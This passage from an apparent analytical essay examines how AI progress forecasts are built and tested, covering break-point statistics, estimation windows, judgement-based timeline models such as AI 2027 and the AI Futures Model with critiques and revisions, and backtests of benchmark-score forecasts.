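F = (RSS of single line − RSS of broken line) ÷ (RSS of broken line ÷ (n − 3))

RSS is again the sum of squared errors, and n is the number of models. Epoch AI's published scores give

F = (236.8 − 138.3) ÷ (138.3 ÷ 14) ≈ 10.0

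If Epoch AI had fixed the date beforehand, F would need to exceed 4.60 to be significant at the 5% level with 17 models, and an F of 10.0 would have a p-value of about 0.7%. But Epoch AI chose the date that made F largest, and the largest of many F values tends to be high even if growth never changed.

*Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) calculates how high the largest F must be to be statistically significant. For a change in one coefficient, a large sample and a search over the middle 70% of the data, the 5% critical value is 8.68 (from tables Andrews corrected in 2003), compared with 3.84 for a date fixed beforehand. The correction is smaller than it would be for thousands of independent tests, because neighbouring dates split the data almost identically and give almost the same F. Trying 5,000 dates instead of 500 therefore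 barely raises the critical value.

Andrews's table does not quite fit this case, since it assumes a large sample and no upward trend in the predictor. Hotelling's *Tubes and Spheres in n-Spaces* (1939) gives a geometric bound that we can use for a small sample with lines that meet. For the release dates of these 17 models, the bound gives a critical value of about 9.3, twice the 4.60 for a fixed date. An analyst who searched for the best date and then used 4.60 could find a break in up to 23% of series that had none.

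Epoch AI's 10.0 narrowly passes the corrected test, with a p-value of about 4% instead of 0.7%. This calculation assumes that deviations from the line are independent and equally large, but neither is quite true. Neighbouring deviations have a correlation of about 0.2, which slightly raises the value needed to pass. The five earliest models also account for nearly four fifths of the remaining squared error, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are especially uncertain. The 2025 data alone were therefore only moderate evidence for a break, and much of the evidence for it comes from models released since.

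Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the method to several breaks. An analyst tests for one break, then for a second given the first, and so on, with a higher critical value at each step. This matters because METR has reported another speed-up. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that scores on AECI, a capability index for Anthropic's models, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with considerable uncertainty about the cause. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and that it guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Largely because of these estimates, all of these forecasters now expect an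 AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

If the 2024 break is real, this would be a second speed-up within about two years. The range of 1.3 to 3 excludes "no change", but it is METR's judgement, not the result of a break test, and the window since October 2025 is only about a year long. Epoch AI's index offers some independent support, since its record outran its own trend in the same period, though by much less than a doubling of the rate would imply. Progress may also be speeding up gradually, in which case analysts will keep finding new "breaks" as more data come in. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method for detecting accelerations assumes a single break and that real accelerations may be more continuous.

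### One model above the trend

A similar correction applies to METR's claim that o3 lay above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). If Kwa and colleagues had decided in advance to test o3, or simply the latest model, the p-value would stand. But they might have remarked on any model that was far from the line. With twelve models and independent deviations, the chance that at least one has a p-value of 0.006 or lower is

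1 − (1 − 0.006)¹² ≈ 7%

If only one of the seven models from 2024 and 2025 could have suggested a recent speed-up, the chance is 4%. Kwa and colleagues do not say which models they would have considered, so the right figure could be anywhere from 0.6% to 7%. They concluded cautiously that growth "may" have been faster in 2024 and early 2025.

One high point is also weak evidence about a slope. A model can be above the line because growth has sped up, because of a one-off improvement, or because the tasks happen to suit it, and the p-value is consistent with all three. Later models help because, if o3 had been a fluke, they should have fallen back towards the old line. Instead, the horizon of Opus 4.6 was more than twice what it would have been if growth had continued at the old rate from o3's high value.

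### What a short window costs

We can calculate how much accuracy a forecaster gives up by discarding old data. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each period it changes by a constant amount plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. A forecaster estimates the constant from the last m changes and projects it T periods ahead. The variance of the forecast error is then

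error variance = σ² × (T + T²/m)

The T inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which no amount of past data can remove. The T²/m comes from the error in the estimated rate. That error has a variance of σ²/m, and the forecast repeats it in every period. If the forecast covers as many periods as the window, the two parts are equal.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on the records of 53 technologies. For each past date, they estimated the rate from the previous five years and compared the resulting forecast with what happened. Errors were larger than the simple formula implies because good years tended to follow good years. Once they allowed for this correlation, the formula described the growth of errors well across very different technologies. This evidence is much broader than the evidence from any AI series, though it concerns costs rather than test scores.

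METR's data up to November 2025, as republished by Epoch AI, can give rough numbers for time horizons. In those data, the longest horizon was 5.4 minutes in mid-2023, and then 8.6, 18.7, 39, 91 and 289 minutes at the end of each following half-year. That makes five changes, averaging 1.15 doublings per half-year with a standard deviation of 0.35. For a forecast two years ahead, T is 4:

six-year window (m = 12): 0.35 × √(4 + 16/12) ≈ 0.8 doublings

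18-month window (m = 3): 0.35 × √(4 + 16/3) ≈ 1.1 doublings

Cutting the window by three quarters increases the typical error by only about a third, because most of the uncertainty in a two-year forecast comes from future shocks. For a forecast ten years ahead, the same cut would raise the typical error from 2.6 to 4.3 doublings, so discarding data increases the error more in distant forecasts.

The formula assumes that the underlying rate never changes. If it did change, the long window is biased because it averages the old rate with the new one. Suppose the rate changed by Δ exactly when the short window begins. The short window then has the smaller expected squared error if

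Δ > σ ÷ √(m × f)

where m is the length of the short window and f is the share of the long window that came before the change. The forecast horizon T cancels out. With σ = 0.35, m = 3 and f = 0.75, Δ has to exceed about 0.23 doublings per half-year. Starting from a doubling time of 207 days, any speed-up to less than about 163 days would justify the short window.

The last three half-years averaged 1.32 doublings, or one every 139 days, comfortably past that threshold. But an average of three changes has a standard error of 0.2 doublings, and the estimate of σ comes from only five changes. Someone who picks these three half-years because they look fast will also overestimate the rate, through the same winner's curse that affects the choice of methods. The forecaster can be right to use the recent data and still expect growth somewhat below the recent average.

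A forecaster can also compromise between the two windows by giving older models less weight or by averaging the forecasts from several windows. Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that including some data from before a break can improve a forecast even when the date of the break is known. The older data add a little bias, but they can reduce noise by more than enough to make up for it.

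### Tests that cover every window

If an analyst compares compute and release date as predictors, tries windows of many lengths, and reports the one in which compute predicts better, the ordinary p-value is too low. An analyst who instead fixes a single arbitrary window may miss a real advantage.

Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, deal with both problems. Their procedure calculates the test statistic for every window length in a range chosen beforehand and takes either the largest value or the average. The critical values account for trying every window length, much as Andrews's do for break dates. The largest value is better at detecting an advantage confined to a few windows, and the average is better at detecting a modest advantage in most of them. They applied the tests to exchange-rate models, where economists had long disagreed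 about whether any model beats a forecast of no change.

These tests need a long series of forecasts, and there have been too few frontier AI models for the tests' critical values to be reliable. But a forecaster can still run every reasonable window and publish all the results. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, the five straight-line windows in the table above give forecasts of 157 to 163 for June 2026. That range just includes the actual value of 162.5, and the average forecast misses by 2.3 points. For November, the forecasts range from 161 to 170 and their average misses by 8.3 points. Averaging avoids relying on the worst window, but it can't account for a jump that came after all the windows ended.

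## Timeline models with parameters set by judgement

A timeline model gives a probability distribution over the date of a stated AI milestone, such as the full automation of coding. No AI system had reached these milestones when forecasters built the models below, so no data could show how much computing power or how long a time horizon the milestones require. The forecasters had to choose those numbers themselves. Fitting past data more closely can't settle these choices, and some of them change the forecast date by many years.

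### Requirements taken from brains and from text

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast human-level AI for 2010 by comparing the speed of computers with that of the human brain, in operations per second. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, nevertheless credits the method with a surprisingly good record, because Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used it around 2000 to forecast human-level AI in the late 2020s.

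Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report instead estimated how much computation it would take, with that year's methods, to train a transformative AI, meaning one with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations, and she gave it 5% of the weight. She gave 10% to her highest anchor, the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Another 10% went to an anchor derived from the size of the human genome. She split 65% among three anchors based on a neural network that does about as much computation per second as the brain. These three differ in how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on its performance. The last 10% covered the possibility that none of these amounts of computation would be enough.

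In Cotra's model, the milestone arrives when a developer can afford the required training run. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, that budgets would double about every two years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. Together, these trends narrow the gap between required and affordable computation by roughly 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Her median estimate for the milestone was about 2050.

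At that rate, moving all the weight from the lowest anchor to the highest would delay the date by more than 40 years. The growth rates also affect the date, and they were inaccurate. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. With that figure and Cotra's other two rates, a gap of ten orders of magnitude closes in 14 years instead of 26.

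Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model set its compute requirement in the same way and had the same problem. It originally gave a date of 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating those values without changing the biological assumptions moves the date about ten years earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

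Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) derives the compute requirement from how hard it is to tell an AI model's writing from a person's. If nobody can tell them apart over the length of a scientific paper, the model can presumably do the work of writing one. A scaling law, which predicts a model's error from its size and its training data, gives the compute needed to reach that point. The forecaster chooses values for the length of text and for how much slower people are than an ideal judge at noticing the difference.

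The scaling law also changed, although it seems to be the empirical part. Epoch AI had used the law that DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model, but in 2024 Epoch AI researchers found that the published coefficients did not fit DeepMind's own data. If the threshold is that an ideal judge needs 2,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) to become 90% sure that a machine wrote a text, a rough calculation gives a requirement of about 10³⁹ operations with the original coefficients and about 10³⁶ with the corrected ones. At the faster rate of progress above, the difference equals more than four years of progress. It is so large because the method extrapolates the law far beyond any model trained so far, and over that distance small changes in the exponents have large effects.

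### The time-horizon extension in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Its forecasters published two models with it to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler model, the time-horizon extension, continues METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for such a coder. It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which comes from METR's data, and a doubling time of 4.5 months, which favours the fast recent trend. The forecasters estimated by judgement the required horizon, how much AI would speed up research along the way, and how long developers would need to make the coder fast and cheap.

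The model gave 45% of its weight to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth slower than exponential. In the superexponential case each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

As n grows, this approaches but never exceeds 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, passing any level a forecaster could require. The table shows the time to reach two levels that individual forecasters chose, excluding research speed-ups and the final delay.

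| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years of work | 234 months | 45 months |

The two forecasters' disagreement about the requirement changes the forecast date by 28 months with exponential growth and by eight months with superexponential growth. The choice of curve thus has a large effect on the date and also changes how much the other choices affect it.

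### titotal's critique and the replies

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding errors and later published a detailed reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

titotal began with the choice of curve. Many curves grow faster than exponentially, and the forecasters had given little reason for preferring theirs. titotal fitted a different three-parameter curve that matched METR's data about equally well and gave a horizon of a few months in 2030, when the forecasters' type of curve was already infinite.

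The forecasters agreed that their reasoning had been underdeveloped, but they now think they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. They argue that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because METR defines a task's length by how long people take to do it. The horizon can reach infinity at a finite level of compute only if its growth becomes superexponential at some point. They also argue that long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so doubling the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years should be easier than doubling it from one minute to two.

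These arguments make it plausible that the curve bends eventually, but they don't show when or how sharply. The forecasters think it conceivable that growth stays nearly exponential until shortly before the end. Eli Lifland, one of them, tried to estimate the bend from his own experience of coding, without first working out what his guesses would imply. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and his comparison of weeks with years implied 0.7. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after 64 months at a constant ratio of 0.93 and after 15 months at 0.7.

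For the next model, the forecasters chose a median of 0.92. They rejected 0.7 partly because it fitted the past badly and partly because it seemed too aggressive compared with other extrapolations. Those reasons are sensible, and the forecasters reported them openly, but the choice is still a forking path because they chose an input to the forecast partly by looking at the forecast it implied.

titotal also objected that the starting horizon hardly mattered. As the last row of the table shows, an AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work would still reach ten years of work within 45 months. The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because in their view the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. If we extend their curve backwards in this way, the doubling time at 15 nanoseconds is about 16 years,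 and the trend needs some 160 years to get from there to 15 minutes.

That answers the extreme case, but it doesn't cover a measurement error. If METR's horizons were all ten times too long, a forecaster would have no reason to lengthen the doubling time. An exponential forecast would move 15 months later, but the superexponential forecast for ten years of work would move less than three months. Because evidence about how capable current AI is barely changes the superexponential date, a forecaster who uses that curve needs to be correspondingly sure of it.

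titotal's most productive test was to run the model backwards. The forecasters had assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and would make it 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrived. The code moved between the two values in equal proportional steps:

halfway value = √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Run into the past, the same rule gives values below 1, as if earlier AI tools had made research slower than having no AI at all. Lifland had meant to apply the rule only to the gain above 1:

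halfway value = 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The error had therefore made research in the middle of the forecast far too fast, and correcting it delayed the median by nine months. After the correction, the superexponential curve fitted past horizons much better and the exponential curve fitted them worse. The forecasters attributed the good fit largely to luck, since they had not checked it before publishing.

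The forecasters made this correction along with others prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own. Together, the changes moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters rightly stress that 30% is still a lot, and the scenario was worth taking seriously even without a 2027 median.

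The critique also found a problem with testing. The forecasters had published a graph of time horizons in the scenario and later added new AI models to it as weak evidence for superexponential growth. The plotted curve was hand-made, and a coding error had changed its shape. The forecasters point out that the curve was higher in 2025 than their model's central path, so the comparison had understated their case. But the comparison cannot test either timeline model, because neither produced the curve.

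### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI capable enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes the human researchers unnecessary too.

The new model ties time horizons to effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs, and the model uses the trend between the two to calculate how much effective compute that horizon requires. The model then simulates how compute, human labour and AI assistance raise effective compute until it reaches that amount. METR's data help set the trend, and past spending and hiring help set the growth of inputs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff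 Model* describes the parameters that have no basis in data as intuitive guesses.

With median parameters and superexponential growth, the AI 2027 model had forecast the superhuman coder for January 2027. The new model forecast it for December 2031. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before full automation, partly because the old model had left out diminishing returns to research. Three other changes added a year each: slower expected growth in compute and staff, the recognition that experiments need computing power as well as researchers, and updated estimates, mostly of horizon growth. The forecasters say these modelling changes altered their views more than the new data did.

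The forecast was still most sensitive to the choice of curve. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group with Lifland, replaced superexponential growth with exponential growth and kept his other parameters fixed, his date for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also switched to the recent doubling time of about four months, the date moved back to 2030. He was unsure whether he should have held the required horizon constant, because a forecaster who believes that horizons never become infinite may also interpret a given horizon differently. He thought the right requirement might be anything from one month to a hundred years.

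titotal doubted that anyone should base decisions on such models, because so much in them is left to judgement. Physicists expect a model to have either a strong theoretical basis or a record of successful tests, and titotal found neither. The forecasters answered that people can't avoid assumptions about AI timelines. For example, someone who decides to spend three years and a lot of money on law school is assuming that lawyers will still have work afterwards. The forecasters argue that intuition plus a model is better than intuition alone. Their best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition.

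The forecasters had published their code, which allowed titotal to find the nine-month interpolation error. This is one argument for modelling, since nobody could have found such an error in a forecast based on a hunch. But it is a reason to write assumptions down, not to trust the resulting percentages. The forecasters don't fully trust them either. In December 2025 Lifland moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages, and Kokotajlo added a year to his.

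### What thousands of simulations leave out

These models run many simulations, each with randomly drawn parameters, and report the share of runs that reach the milestone by each date. More draws make that share more precise. With 10,000 draws, a probability of 55% has a standard error of half a percentage point. When the AI 2027 forecasters corrected their model, the probability for the end of 2027 fell by 25 percentage points, which is fifty times that standard error.

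More draws could not have revealed the problem, because every run used the same equations. Every run contained the interpolation error and treated researchers as the only input to software progress, and every superexponential run shortened each doubling by exactly 10%. If a missing factor makes the date in every run a year too early, the average is also a year too early, and the error can't be detected from the spread. The simulation measures how much the date varies when the chosen parameters vary within their chosen ranges. Uncertainty about the equations themselves, called structural uncertainty, is additional.

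A forecaster can represent some of it by weighting several models, as with the growth curves earlier, but this covers only structures that someone has thought of. For the rest, the AI Futures forecasters adjust the output by hand. Lifland moved the date by which he was 90% sure of an Automated Coder from 2062 to 2085. In August 2026 his colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Kokotajlo had widened his distribution in both directions, but Lifland and Halstead mostly gave more probability to later dates. Within three months of Halstead's adjustment, the forecasters were surprised in the other direction, toward earlier dates.

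### Three revisions in 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The reasons included both new data (METR's revised task suite and its results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) and new judgements. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, partly after re-examining existing data, and lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

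A simplified calculation can separate the effects of the last two changes. It starts from the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6, about 70 minutes, and assumes that each doubling takes 0.92 times as long as the last. The faster doubling time then brings the date forward by about a year. The lower requirement brings it forward by only two or three months, though with exponential growth it would have been six. Most of the effect thus came from the doubling time, which can be checked against METR's data.

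In August AI Futures Project reduced its dependence on time horizons. It added two other ways to set the compute requirement, one from the revenue of AI companies and one from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20:

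(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 19, which is about 4.2 doublings

4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months, or May 2028

The table changes one input at a time, using alternatives that the forecasters mention.

| Input changed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.04, Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, from a METR study | spring 2030 |
| Present uplift 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
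| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

This model improves on the time-horizon model because the unknown future requirement matters less. But the estimate of how much AI helps engineers today moves the forecast date by more than two and a half years. METR thought its estimate was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part in the study, while Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their gains.

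All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident because he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. That precaution helps, but the methods were not independent, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and the rest of the model was shared. According to a footnote, the forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

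Despite this agreement, the forecasts were far off. On 10 November Lifland and colleagues revised them in response to METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic. METR guessed that AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, which would mean that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive.

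The surprise depends heavily on METR's figures. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, METR's other assumptions about the difficulty of test questions gave acceleration factors from 1.1 to 2.9. With the same 80% share, AI alone would then make progress 1.08 to 2.5 times as fast, and the low end of that range leaves little to explain.

Lifland and colleagues reused the August model but kept only the simulated runs that showed a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later, because progress then appeared to be accelerating less steeply. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group's new forecast of 2027 assumes that developers do not deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had given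 the milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Choosing which new observation to match is also a fork. Eleven days later Naam calculated that, at an 80% success rate, the AI 2027 scenario implies horizons 111 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own research, and 114 times as long as Google's. By METR's estimate, the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the same scenario. Both comparisons can be right because they concern different quantities. But a forecaster who had kept only the runs that matched OpenAI's horizons would probably have moved the date later.

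### Learning or refitting

Forecasters should revise their forecasts when new data arrive. If the old model produces the new forecast when only the data are updated, the forecaster has learned something within a structure that can still be tested. If the forecaster also changes the equations or the inputs set by judgement until the output looks reasonable, the new model will fit everything known so far, so its fit is not evidence of skill.

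Discarding runs that contradict the data resembles learning, because it is the ordinary rule for updating probabilities. It works well when the model gave the observation a reasonable chance. When fewer than one run in 25 survives, the equations themselves come into doubt. Suppose a forecaster was 80% sure of the model's structure, and the observation had a probability of 4% under the model and 30% if the structure was wrong. The probability that the structure is right is now

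(0.8 × 0.04) ÷ (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30) ≈ 35%

Under these assumptions, the forecast from the surviving runs should get only about a third of the weight, and models that nobody has written yet should get the rest. Lifland and colleagues seem to accept this. They treated the August model as wrong, looked for reasons without reaching a firm conclusion, and relied on the simple extrapolations as well as the filtered runs.

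An AI Futures Project forecaster told a reader that a year of new data should on average narrow a forecast's distribution, though it could easily widen it. Revisions should also be unpredictable, because a forecaster who expects to move the date earlier next quarter ought to move it now. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was 2028 in April 2025. It moved later during that year, then earlier in each of the three 2026 revisions. Three moves in one direction are too few to show a bias, especially since the milestone's definition changed along the way.

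A better test needs a dated copy of each model, with its code and every forecaster's parameters, saved before the new data came in. At each revision, the forecasters would first run the old copy on the new data and publish the result. They would then change the inputs set by judgement one at a time, then the equations, and report how far each change moves the predicted date. They would also keep scoring the old copies, so that readers could see whether the changes improved later predictions or only explained earlier misses.

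The AI Futures Project already does part of this. It keeps dated forecasts online, so it could show that the August model had assigned the November speed-up a probability of less than 4%. It broke down the five-year shift of December 2025 by cause and listed the reasons for the April revision. It also grades the scenario itself. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put quantitative progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate later raised to about 75%. But the project did not report how much of the April shift would have occurred with the old judgements unchanged, so readers can't tell how much of that revision came from the data.

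## Testing forecasting methods on past data

Nobody can backtest a forecast of full coding automation, since no AI system has reached that milestone. Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check because researchers have several years of scores. A backtest on those scores gives better evidence than in-sample fit if nothing from the test period influenced the forecast.

### An expanding window, step by step

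A common design for a backtest is the expanding window, in which the analyst takes these steps:

1. Put the AI models in order of release date and divide them into groups.
2. Fit the forecasting method to the first group, forecast the scores of the second group and record the errors.
3. Add the second group to the data, fit the method again and forecast the third group.
4. Carry on to the last group, combine the errors and compare them with the errors of a baseline forecast.

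Analysts often combine the errors into a root-mean-square error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √(average of (forecast − actual score)²)

If scores run from 0 to 1, an RMSE of 0.08 means forecasts typically miss by about 8 percentage points. RMSE gives large misses more weight than small ones.

Tests on past data have to group AI models by release date. Machine-learning researchers usually split their data at random, but a random split could let a method use models from late 2024 to "forecast" one from early 2024, and real forecasters never have data from later models.

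The choice of baseline also matters. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated questions. They forecast each model's scores on newer questions rather than the scores of new models, but they tested their methods in the same way. Repeating the latest yearly score gave errors about a third smaller than using the average of all past scores. On LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, repeating the latest monthly score cut the error by 45%. An elaborate method could therefore easily beat the historical average and still do worse than repeating the last score.

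### Six routes to a benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six methods. Two of them predict a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or from the logarithm of its training compute. The other four first predict a measure of general capability and then convert it into a score:

capability = c × release date + d

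score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a × capability + b)))

One capability measure is the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The analysts fitted the straight line to frontier models only and the S-curve to all models, which gave the second step more data.

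The analysts used 38 models from a public leaderboard of open models, with scores on six benchmarks (IFEval, BBH, MATH Level 5, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro) that cover following instructions, reasoning, mathematics and specialist knowledge. They divided the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, which gave three splits to test on. They first tested how well each predictor alone forecast the scores of later models, including those not at the frontier.

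| Predictor | Test error (RMSE) |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.068 |
| Elo rating | 0.080 |
| Logarithm of training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

This ranking compares predictors that become available at different times. An analyst needs a new model's scores on the other five benchmarks to calculate its principal component, and a model gets an Elo rating only after people have used it. Such information makes predictions much more accurate. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts the scores of newly released models from older models plus a few of the new model's own results. For DeepSeek-R1, the median error fell from 12.0 points with one known result to 3.7 points with ten. But someone forecasting next year's models has no results from those models yet.

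Pimpale and colleagues then tested the complete routes, this time scoring only frontier models.

| Capability measure in between | Starting from log compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date was the worst single predictor in the first test, but the two best routes in the second test both start from it, probably because that test leaves out weaker models. Companies keep releasing small, cheap models, so release date is a poor predictor of any given model's performance but a better predictor of the best model's.

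A forecaster could not have identified the good routes from in-sample fit. The straight lines from date and from compute to both capability measures all had an R² above 0.91, but the route from compute through Elo had twice the error of the route from date through Elo.

For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method, which predicts from release date through Elo. Most frontier developers no longer publish training compute, and many frontier models lack some of the benchmark scores that a principal component requires, but almost all have an Elo rating. Because they chose the method largely for the availability of data, their choice is less exposed to the winner's curse than choosing the method with the smallest error would have been.

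### Whether three splits can rank four predictors

If two predictors are equally good, one of them will win all three splits a quarter of the time. The analyst would need six splits for a predictor's winning all of them to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

A t-test also uses the size of the differences. With three splits, the average difference between two predictors is significant only if it is at least about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the difference across splits. The first principal component beat Elo by 0.012, so the standard deviation would have to be below about 0.005. It beat release date by 0.078, so the standard deviation could be as high as about 0.03. The backtest may therefore show that release date is a worse predictor than the principal component for models in general, but it can hardly show that the principal component is better than Elo. Using six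 benchmarks adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same models were tested on all six.

The test on frontier models has even less data. A model is on the frontier for a benchmark if no earlier model scored higher. The first group of models runs from March 2023 to about January 2024, and the three test groups cover the rest of 2024 up to September. Across the six benchmarks, there are only about 15 frontier results in the test groups, based on a count from the published scores that leaves out ties because the scores are rounded. Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B account for eight of these results. MuSR has none, because no later model beat one released around January 2024.

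The analysts also did not report a baseline. A simple one would forecast that the best score so far will not be beaten. A rough calculation from the same data gives this rule an RMSE of 0.08 to 0.12, depending on where the groups divide and how the errors are averaged. The best route's RMSE of 0.082 could therefore represent a skill of anywhere from zero to about 0.3.

Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They warn that the frontier errors are likely to be noisy, that some test periods lasted only two months, and that they have little evidence about longer forecasts. But their main forecasts were for almost a year ahead.

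### What happened to the forecasts

The paper, published in February 2025, forecast scores for January 2026 on three benchmarks for AI agents: SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and human experts score 1. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the paper gave a "low-elicitation" forecast for models in a simple agent program and a "high-elicitation" forecast for the best public results, which often rely on better tools, tailored prompts or more computing power.

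Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the end-of-2025 results and most of the starting scores. The skill figures compare each forecast with a forecast of no change.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start of 2025 | Forecast for January 2026 | Best score at the end of 2025 | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high elicitation | 71.7% | 87% | 80.9% | 0.34 |
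| Cybench, high elicitation | 35% | 66% | 82% | 0.66 |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.23 |

All three forecasts beat a forecast of no change, but the skill on SWE-bench Verified depends on the starting score. The starting score of 71.7% is the result OpenAI had announced for o3. Starting from 62.2%, the leaderboard result that Pimpale and colleagues cite for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doubles the skill to 0.67.

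The two high-elicitation forecasts missed by 6 and 16 points, in opposite directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo also found progress on SWE-bench Verified surprisingly slow in 2025. The RE-Bench comparison is less fair because the forecast was based on METR's results, which involved little elicitation, while the final score was achieved by Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems.

The low-elicitation forecasts were much too cautious. The paper forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026, but *AI in 2025*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both reached 74% in November 2025. It does not name the agent program. The paper also expected low-elicitation scores to reach 90% in January 2028. At least 16 months before then, by 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed three models above 96%, all running in Mini-SWE-agent,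 a deliberately minimal program.

The high-elicitation forecast for Cybench was that scores would reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. According to *Cybench*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.6 solved every challenge in every trial. It was released in February 2026, before the interval begins. But Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges, and the model would have scored 87.5% if it had failed the other five.

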